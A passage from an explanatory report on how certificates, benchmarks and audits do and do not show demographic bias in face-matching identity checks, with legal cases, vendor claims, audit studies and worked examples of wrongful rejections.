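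Some studies find that labels work, but *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally had no effect on trust in AI systems, except among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. When asked who should award a label, 49% of the Swiss participants named the government, 37% a non-governmental organisation and 5% a company.

People also misread what labels cover. Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people about the Swiss label's four criteria. Eleven understood "security" roughly as the label's owner did, but only two understood "fair user interaction" that way. The owner's definition of that criterion includes equal treatment and a ban on price discrimination based on personal data. On an identity check, one person might take "fair" to mean equal rejection rates, and another might think it means the check rarely rejects anyone.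 Some interviewees worried that a label without accuracy figures would encourage "blind trust".

Trust based on a certificate may not survive a failure. *Certified But Imperfect*, by the consultancy OwnYourAI, summarises an experiment with 644 people on a system for identifying bacteria. Certification reportedly raised trust by about a tenth before people used the system, and made them slightly less vigilant. After they had used it, its reliability mattered far more than its certificate, and a certified system that performed badly disappointed people more than an uncertified one. A failure can also damage trust in other seals. In *Investigating the Emergence and Consequences of Consumer Skepticism toward Web Seals*, an experiment with 757 people, Lins, Greulich and colleagues found that scepticism about seals made consumers mistrust providers and feel less protected.

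### Users who cannot choose, and customers who can

Most of these experiments asked people whether they would use a system. Applicants for unemployment benefits have no such choice, so a rise in "willingness to use" means little for them. The job-applicant scenarios are closer to their situation, because candidates rarely choose an employer's software. *Enhancing Perceived Fairness of AI-Based Personnel Selection Procedures* reports an experiment with 180 people in which the effect of a certificate on perceived fairness depended heavily on whether they trusted the label. But participants in these studies were imagining a decision and had not lost a month's income because a camera under-exposed their face.

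For people without a choice, a certificate may matter most after a rejection. If a caseworker takes it as proof that the app is right, the rejected applicant looks like a fraudster. But a certificate is very poor evidence against any one rejected applicant. In the example near the start, a matcher that met both of NIST's limits rejected about 800 legitimate people and nearly 100 impostors, so roughly 89% of the people it rejected were legitimate.

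Business customers can choose which system to use, and a label may lead them to decide quickly. Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, showed 16 people, most of whom worked with AI, labels modelled on the EU's energy labels. One software developer liked being able to decide immediately. Another participant found the label very consumer-friendly, "if what it says is true". Some participants misunderstood parts of the label, and the group disagreed about whether companies should certify themselves. A customer in a hurry should at least read the certifier's terms. Edelman found that TRUSTe's terms forbade users to rely on its certifications.

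### How vendors describe NIST's benchmark

Persona, an identity-verification vendor, lists NIST's benchmark under the heading "Third-party audits". In *How we're reducing AI bias at Persona* (Lee, 2022; updated January 2026), a product manager writes that the models behind the company's checks did exceptionally well "across all demographics". The article gives a false match rate of 0.00086 in the worst group and a false non-match rate of 0.0019.

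NIST tested algorithms, not Persona's product. It measured false matches on high-quality portraits, and false non-matches on airport photos at a stricter threshold. If Persona's figures come from these tables, they mix two settings, though in this case that makes the algorithm look slightly worse than it is. The phrase "across all demographics" overstates the second figure, because NIST breaks down false non-matches only by region of birth.

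The worst group's false match rate, about 1 in 1,160, is almost 29 times NIST's overall rate of 0.00003. Paravision reports the same worst-group figure for its own algorithm, so Persona may be using Paravision's matcher. But Lee names neither the supplier nor the version, so a customer cannot look up the result. To the company's credit, the article refers to "underlying core models", warns that laboratory settings differ from real use, and urges customers to give people the check rejects other ways to prove their identity.

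Another vendor, ID-Pal, makes a bolder claim. In O'Farrell, *Up to 5x less demographic bias than the next best global solution*, its chief technology officer writes that NIST's evaluations have proved the advantage in the title. The article does not name the algorithm, the competitor, the date or the measure of bias, and NIST's measures can rank products differently. Even if the claim is true, false matches could still differ widely between groups. ID-Pal's product could have 20 times as many false matches for its worst group as for its best and still have "five times less bias" than a competitor whose ratio is 100.

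The article also refers to products that fail "NIST's FRTE standards", but the benchmark has no pass mark, so no product can pass or fail it. Grother states that the benchmarks are not certification or procurement. NIST's results page on demographic effects does not include this warning, and adding it would make the results harder to misuse.

An honest vendor could write: "NIST tested version 7.3 of our face-matching algorithm on stored photographs in May 2026. It did not test our app, our document check or our liveness check." A customer can verify this statement, though it sounds less impressive than "third-party audit".

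### A notice that people can use

A user needs to know how often the check goes wrong, for whom, and what to do next. The benefits agency could show this notice before the camera opens (the results are invented):

> An independent laboratory tested this app in September 2026. We chose the laboratory and paid for the test. The app wrongly turned away about 5 in every 100 people overall, and about 7 in every 100 people aged 70 and over. If the app turns you away, this does not mean we suspect you of fraud. You can book a video call with a trained member of staff or visit an office, and your application will keep its original date.

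The agency should show the last paragraph again after a rejection, when people most need it. The agency should also leave out the word "fair", because readers will disagree about what it means.

A business customer needs a little more, on one page:

| Fact | Example |
|---|---|
| What the laboratory tested | App 4.2 with face matcher 7.3, at a threshold of 0.40 and with three attempts |
| What counted as a pass | The app turns away at most 10% of any group, no group is more than 3 percentage points above the average, and every group meets a maximum false match rate |
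| Wrongful rejections | 5% of all 3,350 people; 7% of the 670 people aged 70 and over, with a plausible range of 5% to 9% |
| False matches | The rate for each group at the same threshold, and the number of people compared |
| What nobody tested | Later versions, other settings, and documents from states outside the test |
| Who chose and paid the laboratory | The agency, for a fixed fee that did not depend on the result |
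| Earlier tests | Version 4.1 failed in March 2026 because it turned away too many people with dark skin |
| When the result stops applying | After two years, or when the vendor changes the matcher, the liveness check or the camera instructions |

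## What a certificate changes in law and public procurement

A customer can ignore a certificate or ask for better evidence. Its effect in law depends on who requires it and for what. A certificate can:

- open a market, when a vendor cannot sell a product or bid for a public contract without it;
- create a presumption of compliance, so that the law treats the holder as having met a requirement unless someone proves otherwise;
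- serve as evidence in a dispute, where a judge weighs it against everything else;
- expose the vendor to a claim of false advertising, if the vendor uses it to suggest something untrue.

Most certificates for remote identity verification open no market and create no presumption, unless a buyer or a specific law gives them that role.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Before selling such a system, its maker must, among other things, examine its data for bias, test its accuracy and complete a conformity assessment. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, including remote biometric identification, which means identifying someone by searching a database, without that person's active involvement. The Act excludes from this category systems whose only purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be.

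The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) illustrate the exclusion with a border gate that compares a traveller's face with the image in their passport chip. A check that compares a selfie with the portrait on a driving licence does much the same thing, so the AI Act does not require any assessment of how its errors differ between groups before a vendor sells it in the EU. Equality and data protection laws still apply.

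The reasons for the exclusion are only partly convincing. The European Commission explains that identification is high-risk because errors may discriminate by age, ethnicity or sex, and because people may feel watched. Someone taking a selfie to open a bank account is unlikely to feel watched, but can still suffer from errors that are more common for some groups. The Act's preamble says verification is likely to have only a minor impact on people's rights, which is doubtful when verification controls access to a benefit.

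Some identity checks may still be high-risk. In the border example, the system counts as remote identification if it also searches for the traveller's face in a criminal database. Some identity services run a similar search for duplicate applicants. A vendor that does so cannot safely assume that the exclusion covers these searches, even if its applicants take part actively by photographing themselves, because a traveller who looks into the camera at a border gate also takes part actively.

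Annex III also includes systems that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits. The European Commission treats connected components as a single system if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. If a failed face check stops a European agency's eligibility software from considering an application, the agency has good reason to treat the check and the software as one high-risk system. The argument is weaker if the application goes to a caseworker instead.

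Even then, the Act would not necessarily require an independent auditor. Makers of benefits systems assess themselves. Makers of biometric identification systems may also do so if they follow harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission has recognised for this purpose. A system that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. A FIDO certificate or a test under ISO/IEC 19795-10 does not create that presumption by itself.

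None of the Annex III duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the law firm Arthur Cox gives the new date as 2 December 2027. The amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the Commission's guidelines will not be binding even in their final form, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. The exclusion of verification is in the Act itself, but the reasoning about searches and combined systems depends on the guidelines.

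Companies that provide qualified trust services in Europe, such as the most secure kind of electronic signature, must already have an accredited body audit them at least every two years to keep their qualified status. These audits cover how the company checks its customers' identities, but they are not designed to measure differences between groups.

### Britain's register of identity services

The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives certification a legal role without making it compulsory. Once an accredited body has certified a service against the government's trust framework, the provider can apply to join a public register. Registered providers may display an official trust mark, and public authorities may share a person's information with them when that person asks for an identity check.

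A company outside the register can still sell identity checks, but if it uses the mark, the government can seek an injunction. Registration is required only for certain privileges, of which access to official records may turn out to be the most valuable. A provider that can confirm someone's details with a public authority may depend less on a blurred photograph of a document, which could help some people whom the checks now reject.

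The government can remove a provider that breaks the framework's rules. But the Act does not create a presumption that a registered service treats groups equally. A person who believes a registered service discriminated against them can still sue under the Equality Act 2010, and the certificate is only one piece of evidence.

### What public buyers can require

US federal agencies must follow NIST's identity guidelines because the White House budget office told them to in 2019. NIST itself cannot order anyone to follow them. Under the budget office's general policy, existing systems have one year to comply with new NIST guidance unless the office directs otherwise. For the revision that contains the 25% limit on differences between groups, that year ended in the summer of 2026.

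Agencies bind their suppliers through contracts. A bank or a state government must follow the guidelines only if another law, a grant condition or a contract requires it. The imagined benefits agency belongs to a state, so it would have to write the limit into its own contract.

The guidelines do not require a certificate from any particular scheme. A federal agency that buys a product with a Kantara certificate has useful evidence, but remains responsible for its choice. If a supplier knowingly makes a false claim of compliance to get paid, the government can recover three times its loss, plus penalties, under the False Claims Act. Because the 25% limit is a number, a laboratory could in principle prove that a supplier's claim to meet it is false.

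Buyers can also make a certificate a condition of bidding. This may change vendors' behaviour faster than legislation would, but too few vendors may qualify. FIDO's registry listed only two face-verification products in May 2026, so a group of agencies that required that certificate would have had at most a handful of bidders.

EU procurement law lets a public buyer ask for a particular label or laboratory report, but requires the buyer to accept equivalent proof. This is a sensible compromise, and an American agency could do something similar. It could require a report from an accredited laboratory that gives each group's error rates at the agency's own settings, and accept any certificate whose test report includes those rates.

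The agency should then attach the report to the contract and have the vendor guarantee that the delivered version matches the tested one. If it doesn't match, the agency can demand repairs, withhold payment or end the contract. The agency might have none of those rights if it relies only on a logo in the sales proposal. An unchecked statement of compliance can also be wrong, as Login.gov's customers learned.

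### The suspension of an Uber Eats courier

Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black man of African descent, began delivering food for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire in November 2019. Uber later required couriers to take selfies, which it compared with their profile photographs. On 30 April 2021 it suspended his account, saying he had shared it with other people. Later that night he received a message that he had failed a face check. He replied that the algorithm seemed to be racist and asked for a human to look at his photos. The next day Uber referred to "continued mismatches" and confirmed its decision.

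Manjang sued for indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation. Uber then gave a different explanation, which *Mr P E Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd* (Employment Tribunals, 2022) sets out. Uber said couriers could choose whether software or people compared their photos. If the software found no match, three people reviewed the photos. A second failure at any later time led to suspension, which the courier could appeal.

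According to Uber, Manjang completed 43 checks between September 2020 and April 2021. He chose the software for 36 and passed them all. He chose human review for the other seven and failed one, in December 2020. The suspension was triggered in late April, when the places and times of four login attempts suggested that more than one person was using the account.

Uber restored Manjang's access on 16 September 2021, after four and a half months, but did not tell him. When Uber first reviewed the failed selfie from December, it could not view the image for privacy reasons. It later recovered the photo, which was dark, and concluded that it probably showed him.

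Uber asked the tribunal to dismiss the claims without a trial, arguing that its records showed the software had never rejected Manjang. His lawyers replied that the records left out photos the app had made him retake. Uber's witness said those retakes did not count as failures because the check had not worked. The judge refused to dismiss the claims, calling the records "only one piece of the puzzle". Employment Tribunals' *Mr P A Edrissa Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd* (2023) largely confirmed that decision.

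The parties settled in March 2024, eight months before a 17-day hearing was due to begin, so no tribunal tested whether the software was biased, as BCLP's *UK HR Two Minute Monthly* (2024) points out. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which helped to fund the case, criticises Uber in *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog* for giving the courier no effective way to challenge his suspension.

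### What a certificate would have proved about Manjang

Even if Uber's face-matching software had held a certificate with error rates for each group, including Black men, the tribunal would first have needed to know what caused the suspension, and the certificate would not have helped establish that. If Uber's account is right, human reviewers made the mistake in December and a separate system flagged the log-ins in April, so the face-matching software was not involved in either. If Manjang's account is right, the tribunal would have needed the missing records.

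To prove indirect discrimination, Manjang had to show that a practice Uber applied to everyone put people of his race at a particular disadvantage, and that it also disadvantaged him. He did not have to explain why it did so. A certificate could have helped either side, but only if it reported error rates by racial group. Unequal rates would have supported Manjang's claim about the software, and equal rates would have supported Uber's defence.

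But even good results for each group would describe single comparisons, while Uber checked couriers again and again. Suppose that a system wrongly fails 1% of checks overall and 1.25% of checks on one group, which is exactly NIST's limit. If failures are independent and two lead to suspension, the chance that a legitimate courier gets suspended within n checks is:

1 − (1 − p)^n − np(1 − p)^(n−1)

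With 43 checks, the suspension rate is 6.9% at an error rate of 1% and 10.1% at 1.25%. A 25% higher error rate per check therefore leads to almost 50% more suspensions. Uber's review of failed software checks would lower both suspension rates, but a certificate would not show by how much, or whether the reviewers treated groups equally.

The tribunal would then have had to consider Manjang himself, and his own record is far better evidence about him than an average for other people. If the software had wrongly rejected 10% of his selfies, he would have had only about a 2% chance of passing 36 checks in a row. Uber's log, if complete, is therefore good evidence that the software usually recognised him. But if the log left out the photos he had to retake, it could fail to show the problem he complained about. A pass rate also doesn't address the argument made by his union, the App Drivers and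 Couriers Union, that the number of selfies Uber demanded amounted to racial harassment, which BBC News reported in *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*.

If Manjang had proved a disadvantage, Uber could still have defended the practice as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Law360's *Uber Payout Offers Employer Lessons On Mitigating Bias* describes the checks as a safety feature introduced to meet Uber's UK licensing requirements. A certificate would have helped to show that Uber chose its software carefully, but not that it needed to suspend people without a working appeal. Uber admitted that staff had sent Manjang's complaint to the wrong team, which could not see the face-check records and sent him standard replies, but denied that any of this had to do with his race.

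A deployer that wants to be able to defend itself or correct its mistakes needs to record the images, score, software version, reviewers' decisions and any requests to retake a photo for each rejection, and keep them at least until the time for appeals and legal claims has passed. British workers normally have three months to bring a discrimination claim, so deleting a rejected selfie after a few days can destroy the best evidence for both sides.

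### IntelliVision's claim of "zero" bias

Manjang's case concerned harm to one person, but the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against misleading advertising without identifying anyone the product rejected. It did so in December 2024 against IntelliVision, a California company whose face recognition software lets people unlock home security systems and smart-home panels. Vendors of remote identity verification, a different kind of product, make similar claims.

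IntelliVision's website advertised "zero gender or racial bias" and training on "millions of faces", and promised that no photo or video could fool the system. According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, the company had no testing to support its claim about bias. Its tests of whether photos and videos could fool the system were too weak to support such an absolute promise, and did not compare demographic groups. It had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people and used technology to create variants of those images.

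IntelliVision had also sent its algorithms to NIST in 2019, 2022 and 2023. NIST's public results showed error rates that differed by sex and region of birth. The company told potential customers its accuracy was among the highest on the market, but in December 2023 its algorithms were not among NIST's top 100 for false non-matches. The results became evidence against the company, so taking part in a respected independent test did not protect it.

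IntelliVision settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's 20-year order bars the company from making claims about accuracy or lack of bias unless it has "competent and reliable testing" when it makes them. Qualified people must carry out the tests objectively, using methods that experts generally accept. The company must record each test's dates, methods and results, the number of people and images used, and any demographic data collected. It must also keep evidence that contradicts its claims.

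The order allows IntelliVision to rely on outside tests, but a certificate alone would be a poor substitute for the test records. If the company cannot reasonably get all the details from an outside tester, it must keep whatever it can get. Any vendor would benefit from negotiating access to the full report before commissioning a test. Each breach of a final order can cost up to $51,744, according to the FTC's announcement.

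The commissioners did not settle what "bias" means. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that unequal error rates are not necessarily the best definition. But because IntelliVision had not defined the word, it needed evidence for every reasonable interpretation, and a customer could reasonably expect equal rates of both false matches and false rejections. By that reasoning, a vendor that passes FIDO's optional evaluation and then advertises "certified unbiased" would struggle to defend the claim, since the evaluation does not compare false matches. The vendor could much more easily defend the statement "The lab found a false reject rate below 6% in each of eight groups."

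It is uncertain how strictly the FTC will police such claims. In December 2025 it cancelled an order against Rytr, an AI writing company. Mintz's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy* (2026) links this to a White House instruction to review all the agency's orders and seek changes to any that unduly burden AI innovation. The order against IntelliVision seems more secure because all five commissioners approved it, according to the FTC, and because it rests on what the company told its customers. In the Rytr decision, by contrast, the FTC objected to condemning a service merely because people could misuse it. The agency does not appear to have changed the IntelliVision order.

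### New York's compulsory audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, allows employers to use certain automated hiring tools only if they have an independent bias audit every year, post a summary online and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool selects or gives high scores to people of each sex and race, and of combinations of the two. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and still comply.

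In early 2024, a study led from Cornell University examined 391 employers and found only 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces human decisions. Employers judge for themselves whether their tool does, and PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* reports that this discretion was one reason for the low numbers. Many employers also did not record applicants' race or sex, which the audits require. By November 2024, at least 116 audits were public.

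New York City relied mainly on complaints to find violations of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), from the compliance website RiskTemplate, reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, while the city had found one. Some of the 17 may have had good explanations, and 32 companies may not represent the whole city, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the city was missing many violations. The city has since promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

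A compulsory audit should be easier for identity verification than for hiring. Nobody knows for certain which candidates an employer should have hired, so New York's audits compare selection rates. An auditor testing identity verification knows who each volunteer is and can count the errors. Regulators could also find the organisations that use it more easily, because anyone who starts an application can see that it requires a selfie, whereas a job candidate may never learn that software ranked their CV.

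A law on identity checks would face other problems much like New York's. Deployers of identity checks also often lack demographic data, and New York's employers and vendors can choose and pay their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories once did. An identity-check law would therefore need a clear definition of who must comply, a public register of audits, a pass mark, and a regulator that inspects a sample of deployers without waiting for complaints. People rejected by a check are poorly placed to enforce such a law because they see only their own case.

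### When the certifier makes a mistake

A wrongly rejected person might also want to sue whoever certified the product. The best-known litigation of this kind concerns breast implants. In 2010, French inspectors found that the company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had filled implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, had approved PIP's quality system, and PIP could not legally sell the implants in Europe without that approval. (TÜV Informationstechnik, which tests products for FIDO, belongs to a different group.)

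TÜV Rheinland had announced its inspections in advance, and PIP hid the industrial silicone. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued the certifier for €40,000. She argued that it would have discovered the fraud if it had checked PIP's invoices and delivery notes.

In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test implants or examine business records, but that a certifier with evidence of a possible problem had to take all necessary steps to investigate. The court accepted that the rules existed to protect patients, but left the conditions for claiming damages to each country's law. Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim because TÜV Rheinland had no such evidence.

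Other claimants did better. In 2020 the same German court ruled in a health insurer's case that a certifier could in principle owe damages to patients, and sent the case back to a lower court. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent. The certifier's liability depended partly on the country and partly on what the judges thought it should have noticed.

Someone wrongly rejected by an identity check would have a harder case. European law made TÜV Rheinland's approval compulsory to protect patients' health, whereas most identity-verification certificates are voluntary and rest on a contract with the vendor. The rejected person usually loses money or time, and courts in many countries are reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss to someone outside the contract. In 1995 Britain's House of Lords rejected even a claim for physical damage, after a classification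 society's surveyor let a ship sail with temporary repairs and it sank. The Lords held that the society owed no duty of care to the owners of the lost cargo.

There are good reasons for limiting liability. A laboratory that earns one fee for a test cannot insure itself cheaply against claims from millions of users, and might respond by testing fewer products or writing longer disclaimers. But a certifier that ignores repeated reports that a product rejects people with dark skin looks much more like the case the Court of Justice described, where a certifier has warning signs.

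Before courts settle the point, a buyer can require the vendor to pass complaints about wrongful rejections to the laboratory and the certification body. It can also choose a scheme that requires the certifier to investigate when complaints reach a stated level and to publish its findings. Where the law allows, the contract can give rejected users a right to a prompt review and compensation from the deployer or vendor, so that they have a remedy without having to prove that the certifier was negligent.

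## Whether audits reduce errors for the groups most affected

Compensation comes after someone has lost money or time, so an audit would do more good if it reduced wrongful rejections, especially for the groups most affected. There is fair evidence that companies fix a fault after outsiders publish it and name the company. But no published study seems to show that an audit led a complete identity check to wrongly reject fewer people.

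To show that audits reduce errors for the most affected groups, researchers would need to know what the error rates would have been without the audits. Comparing error rates before and after an audit isn't enough, because vendors improve their software all the time and would have made some of those improvements anyway. A better study would measure error rates for many products, audit a random half of them, and then measure them all again. The Gujarat experiment used random assignment and linked better audits to lower pollution, but nobody appears to have run such an experiment on face recognition.

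### The companies that Gender Shades named

The best-known evidence is *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019), a follow-up to Gender Shades, the MIT study of software that guesses a person's gender from a photo. In May 2017, the MIT researchers tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii on photos of members of parliament. They sent the companies a version of the results without company names that December, and published the names in February 2018. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini tested the three companies' new versions on the same photos, along with products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

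The gap in this table is the difference between the highest and lowest error rates among four groups: darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 (percentage points) | Gap, 2018 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
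| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |

The three named companies narrowed their gaps by cutting error rates for darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points, without making results worse for any other group.

The audit probably caused much of this. All three companies released new versions within about six months of receiving the results, and IBM and Microsoft mentioned Gender Shades when they announced theirs. But the size of the effect is unknown, because without 2017 figures for Amazon and Kairos, nobody can tell whether those two were improving just as fast. Kairos was also a poor comparison because it had publicly responded to the first audit and may have started fixing its system as a result. Buolamwini worked on both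 studies, so the follow-up was not an independent check.

The measured error rate also depends on which photos the tester counts. IBM reported 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test, counting only the answers that its software gave with at least 99% confidence. Raji and Buolamwini measured 17% and left out photos in which the software found no face.

A larger problem is that Gender Shades tested gender classification, which is a different task from identity verification. A gender classifier assigns one of two labels to a single photo, whereas a face matcher has to tell apart two women of the same age and skin tone. Training on more photos of dark-skinned women could fix the first kind of error without fixing the second. Gender Shades is therefore good evidence that publicity can make companies act, but little evidence of how far an audit would reduce matching errors.

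### Whether the improvement lasted and spread

*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested systems from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai in October 2019, using 1,600 photos of 80 celebrities. Earlier audits had named Microsoft and Amazon for their errors in guessing gender, but nobody had publicly audited Clarifai. The table gives the gap in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups, in percentage points.

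| Company | Guessing gender | Naming the celebrity | Estimating age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.3 | 3.9 | 29.5 |
| Amazon | 0.5 | 6.7 | 29.1 |
| Clarifai | 19.1 | 10.5 | 11.2 |

Amazon's gap in guessing gender had almost disappeared, although part of the fall from 31.4 points may be due to different photos. Raji and colleagues suggest that companies may fix only the tasks that auditors test in public. The large gaps in estimating age are consistent with that idea but do not prove it, because nobody had measured those gaps earlier and age may be harder to estimate for some groups. Each group contained only 20 celebrities, so one person who looks young for their age could noticeably shift the result. The two audited companies still had gaps of several points in naming celebrities, which is the task closest to identity verification.

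An audit can also miss people who belong to none of the groups it tests. Raji and colleagues mention transgender Uber drivers who could not get into their accounts because facial analysis failed. A company that works only on differences in error rates between men and women, or between people with lighter and darker skin, has little reason to notice such failures.

Megvii's improvement may not have extended to faces unlike those in the first test. In *Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (2024), Jaiswal, Ganai and colleagues tested gender classifiers on photos of 6,579 cricketers. For players from Bangladesh, India, Pakistan and the West Indies, the accuracy of Megvii's product differed between men and women by up to 38.5 percentage points. For players from Australia, England, New Zealand and South Africa, the largest difference was 10 points. Gender Shades had used photos of African and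 European politicians, so Megvii could have fixed the published fault without improving its results for South Asian women. But the cricket study also used blurred, noisy and masked versions of the photos, and its largest gaps may come from those.

*Two-Face* (2021) also cites audits that found differences persisting after Gender Shades, and results that varied with the test date. It concludes that outsiders need to repeat their audits regularly, as NIST does.

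### What repeated NIST testing shows

Face matching has become much more accurate under NIST's tests. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, errors on good frontal photos fell by two-thirds between 2020 and 2025. By January 2025 the best algorithm wrongly rejected 0.13% of matching pairs at an overall false match rate of about 1 in 33,000.

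Poor photos still cause far more errors. In March 2026 the algorithm that did best on mugshots missed about 1 in 500 matching pairs, but it missed about 1 in 30 when comparing visa photos with kiosk pictures. Selfies are probably more like kiosk pictures than mugshots, since both are taken without a photographer. Grother lists very poor image quality, long-term ageing, children and injuries as the main remaining sources of error. Comparing a dim selfie with a nine-year-old passport photo involves both poor image quality and ageing.

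Progress may also be slowing. *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition* (Klare, 2025), by a scientist at the vendor Rank One Computing, compared leading algorithms from the previous three years with older ones. Accuracy on mugshots had hardly changed. Errors on visa and border photos had fallen by a factor of 1.5, but would have fallen by a factor of 2.8 if they had kept halving every two years, as they had over the long run.

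Differences between groups have not narrowed consistently. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give the same overall false match rate, so a more accurate algorithm does not necessarily produce fewer false matches for the worst-served group. The Federation of American Scientists examined eight companies that had each submitted at least four versions by March 2025. It compared false match rates for people born in West Africa and Eastern Europe, for women and men, and for people over 65 and those aged 20 to 35. All three differences narrowed over time for Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One. SenseTime's differences grew, and the other four companies had mixed results. Among the ten leading algorithms, the false match rate for West Africans was still, on average, about 23 times the rate for Eastern Europeans.

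Published test results seem to help vendors that want to fix a fault, but they don't seem to force other vendors to fix theirs. Klare told the Federation of American Scientists that NIST's evaluations had helped his company find and reduce differences between racial groups. A vendor has an interest in saying so, but Rank One's results fit the claim. SenseTime took the same tests, and its differences grew.

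The trend alone cannot show whether testing reduced errors, because all eight companies took the tests, leaving no untested group for comparison. Over the same years, vendors gained better neural networks and larger collections of photos, and journalists, legislators and customers began to ask about bias. Vendors also choose which versions to submit and can skip the tests if they expect bad results. NIST could learn more by sending detailed results for each group to a random half of the vendors six months before the rest, then comparing the two halves' next submissions. Delaying results for the other half would be a drawback, but the comparison would give the first real estimate of what the testing achieves.

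### Which causes a vendor can repair

Even an audit that a vendor takes seriously can remove only some of the causes of wrongful rejection.

| Cause | Who can act | What an audit can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Training photos that include too few people from a group | The vendor | Error rates for each group, which show where to retrain |
| A badly chosen threshold | The deployer, with the vendor's advice | Both error rates for each group at several thresholds |
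| Poor instructions or exposure during the selfie | The vendor | A record of which step fails, for whom and in what light |
| Old phones | The deployer, by offering a kiosk or an office | Results by type of phone |
| Small, worn or outdated document portraits | The authority that issues the document | Results by type and age of document |
| No accepted document | The issuing authority, or the deployer by accepting other evidence | Usually nothing, because volunteers need a document to take part |
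| Too few attempts, or too short a list of accepted documents | The deployer | A test at the deployer's own settings |

Microsoft responded to Gender Shades by fixing a cause of error within its control. Biometric Update's *Microsoft retrains facial recognition AI to better recognize gender across skin tones* reports that the company expanded its training and test data, collected more varied photos and improved the classifier. Microsoft said these changes cut errors for women to a ninth of their previous level.

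Retraining a face matcher is less certain to work. The Federation of American Scientists describes a dataset that had equal numbers of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces, but in which the Asian and Indian faces consistently appeared larger. It also cites experiments in which less balanced data gave better results.

Collecting more photos to reduce errors for a group can harm the people it is meant to help. Raji and colleagues describe how IBM built its Diversity in Faces dataset from Flickr photos of people who had not agreed to appear in a face recognition dataset. An auditor who recommends collecting more data from a group should also ask how the vendor will obtain consent.

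A vendor can also respond to an audit in a way that hurts the affected group. If the report criticises only false matches, the quickest remedy is to raise the match threshold, which would reject more legitimate people. Better camera instructions may help people with dark skin who have recent phones, but do nothing for those whose phones take poor pictures in any light.

### A million applicants

How much a repair helps depends on how many people fail at the step it fixes. In this invented example, a benefit has a million legitimate applicants, 800,000 from group A and 200,000 from group B. The percentages are shares of all applicants in each group, and each person counts only at the step that stops them.

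| Step | Group A rejected | Group B rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Document photo and check | 5.0% | 9.0% |
| Selfie and liveness check | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| Face matcher | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| All steps | 8.0% | 15.0% |

On the first attempt, the app wrongly rejects 94,000 people (64,000 in group A and 30,000 in group B). The matcher accounts for half a percentage point of the seven-point gap between the groups.

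The matcher fails NIST's limit, which allows a group's rejection rate to be at most 25% above the overall rate. Among people who reach the matcher, it rejects 0.66% overall, so the limit for group B is 0.82%, but it rejects 1.16% of that group. The vendor retrains the matcher until it rejects 0.5% of all group B applicants, the same share as in group A. The matcher then passes, and 1,000 fewer people are wrongly rejected.

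The agency then allows a second attempt. Suppose half of the rejected people in group A pass, but only 40% in group B, because more people in group B have a bad portrait or an old phone that causes the same failure again. Finally, the agency offers a video call with a trained reviewer. Suppose 60% of those still rejected in group A and 50% in group B complete the call, and reviewers accept 90% of the people who complete it.

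| Stage | Group A still rejected | Group B still rejected | Wrongful rejections removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt, before the audit | 64,000 (8.0%) | 30,000 (15.0%) | |
| The matcher passes its audit | 64,000 (8.0%) | 29,000 (14.5%) | 1,000 |
| Second attempt | 32,000 (4.0%) | 17,400 (8.7%) | 43,600 |
| Human review | 14,720 (1.8%) | 9,570 (4.8%) | 25,110 |

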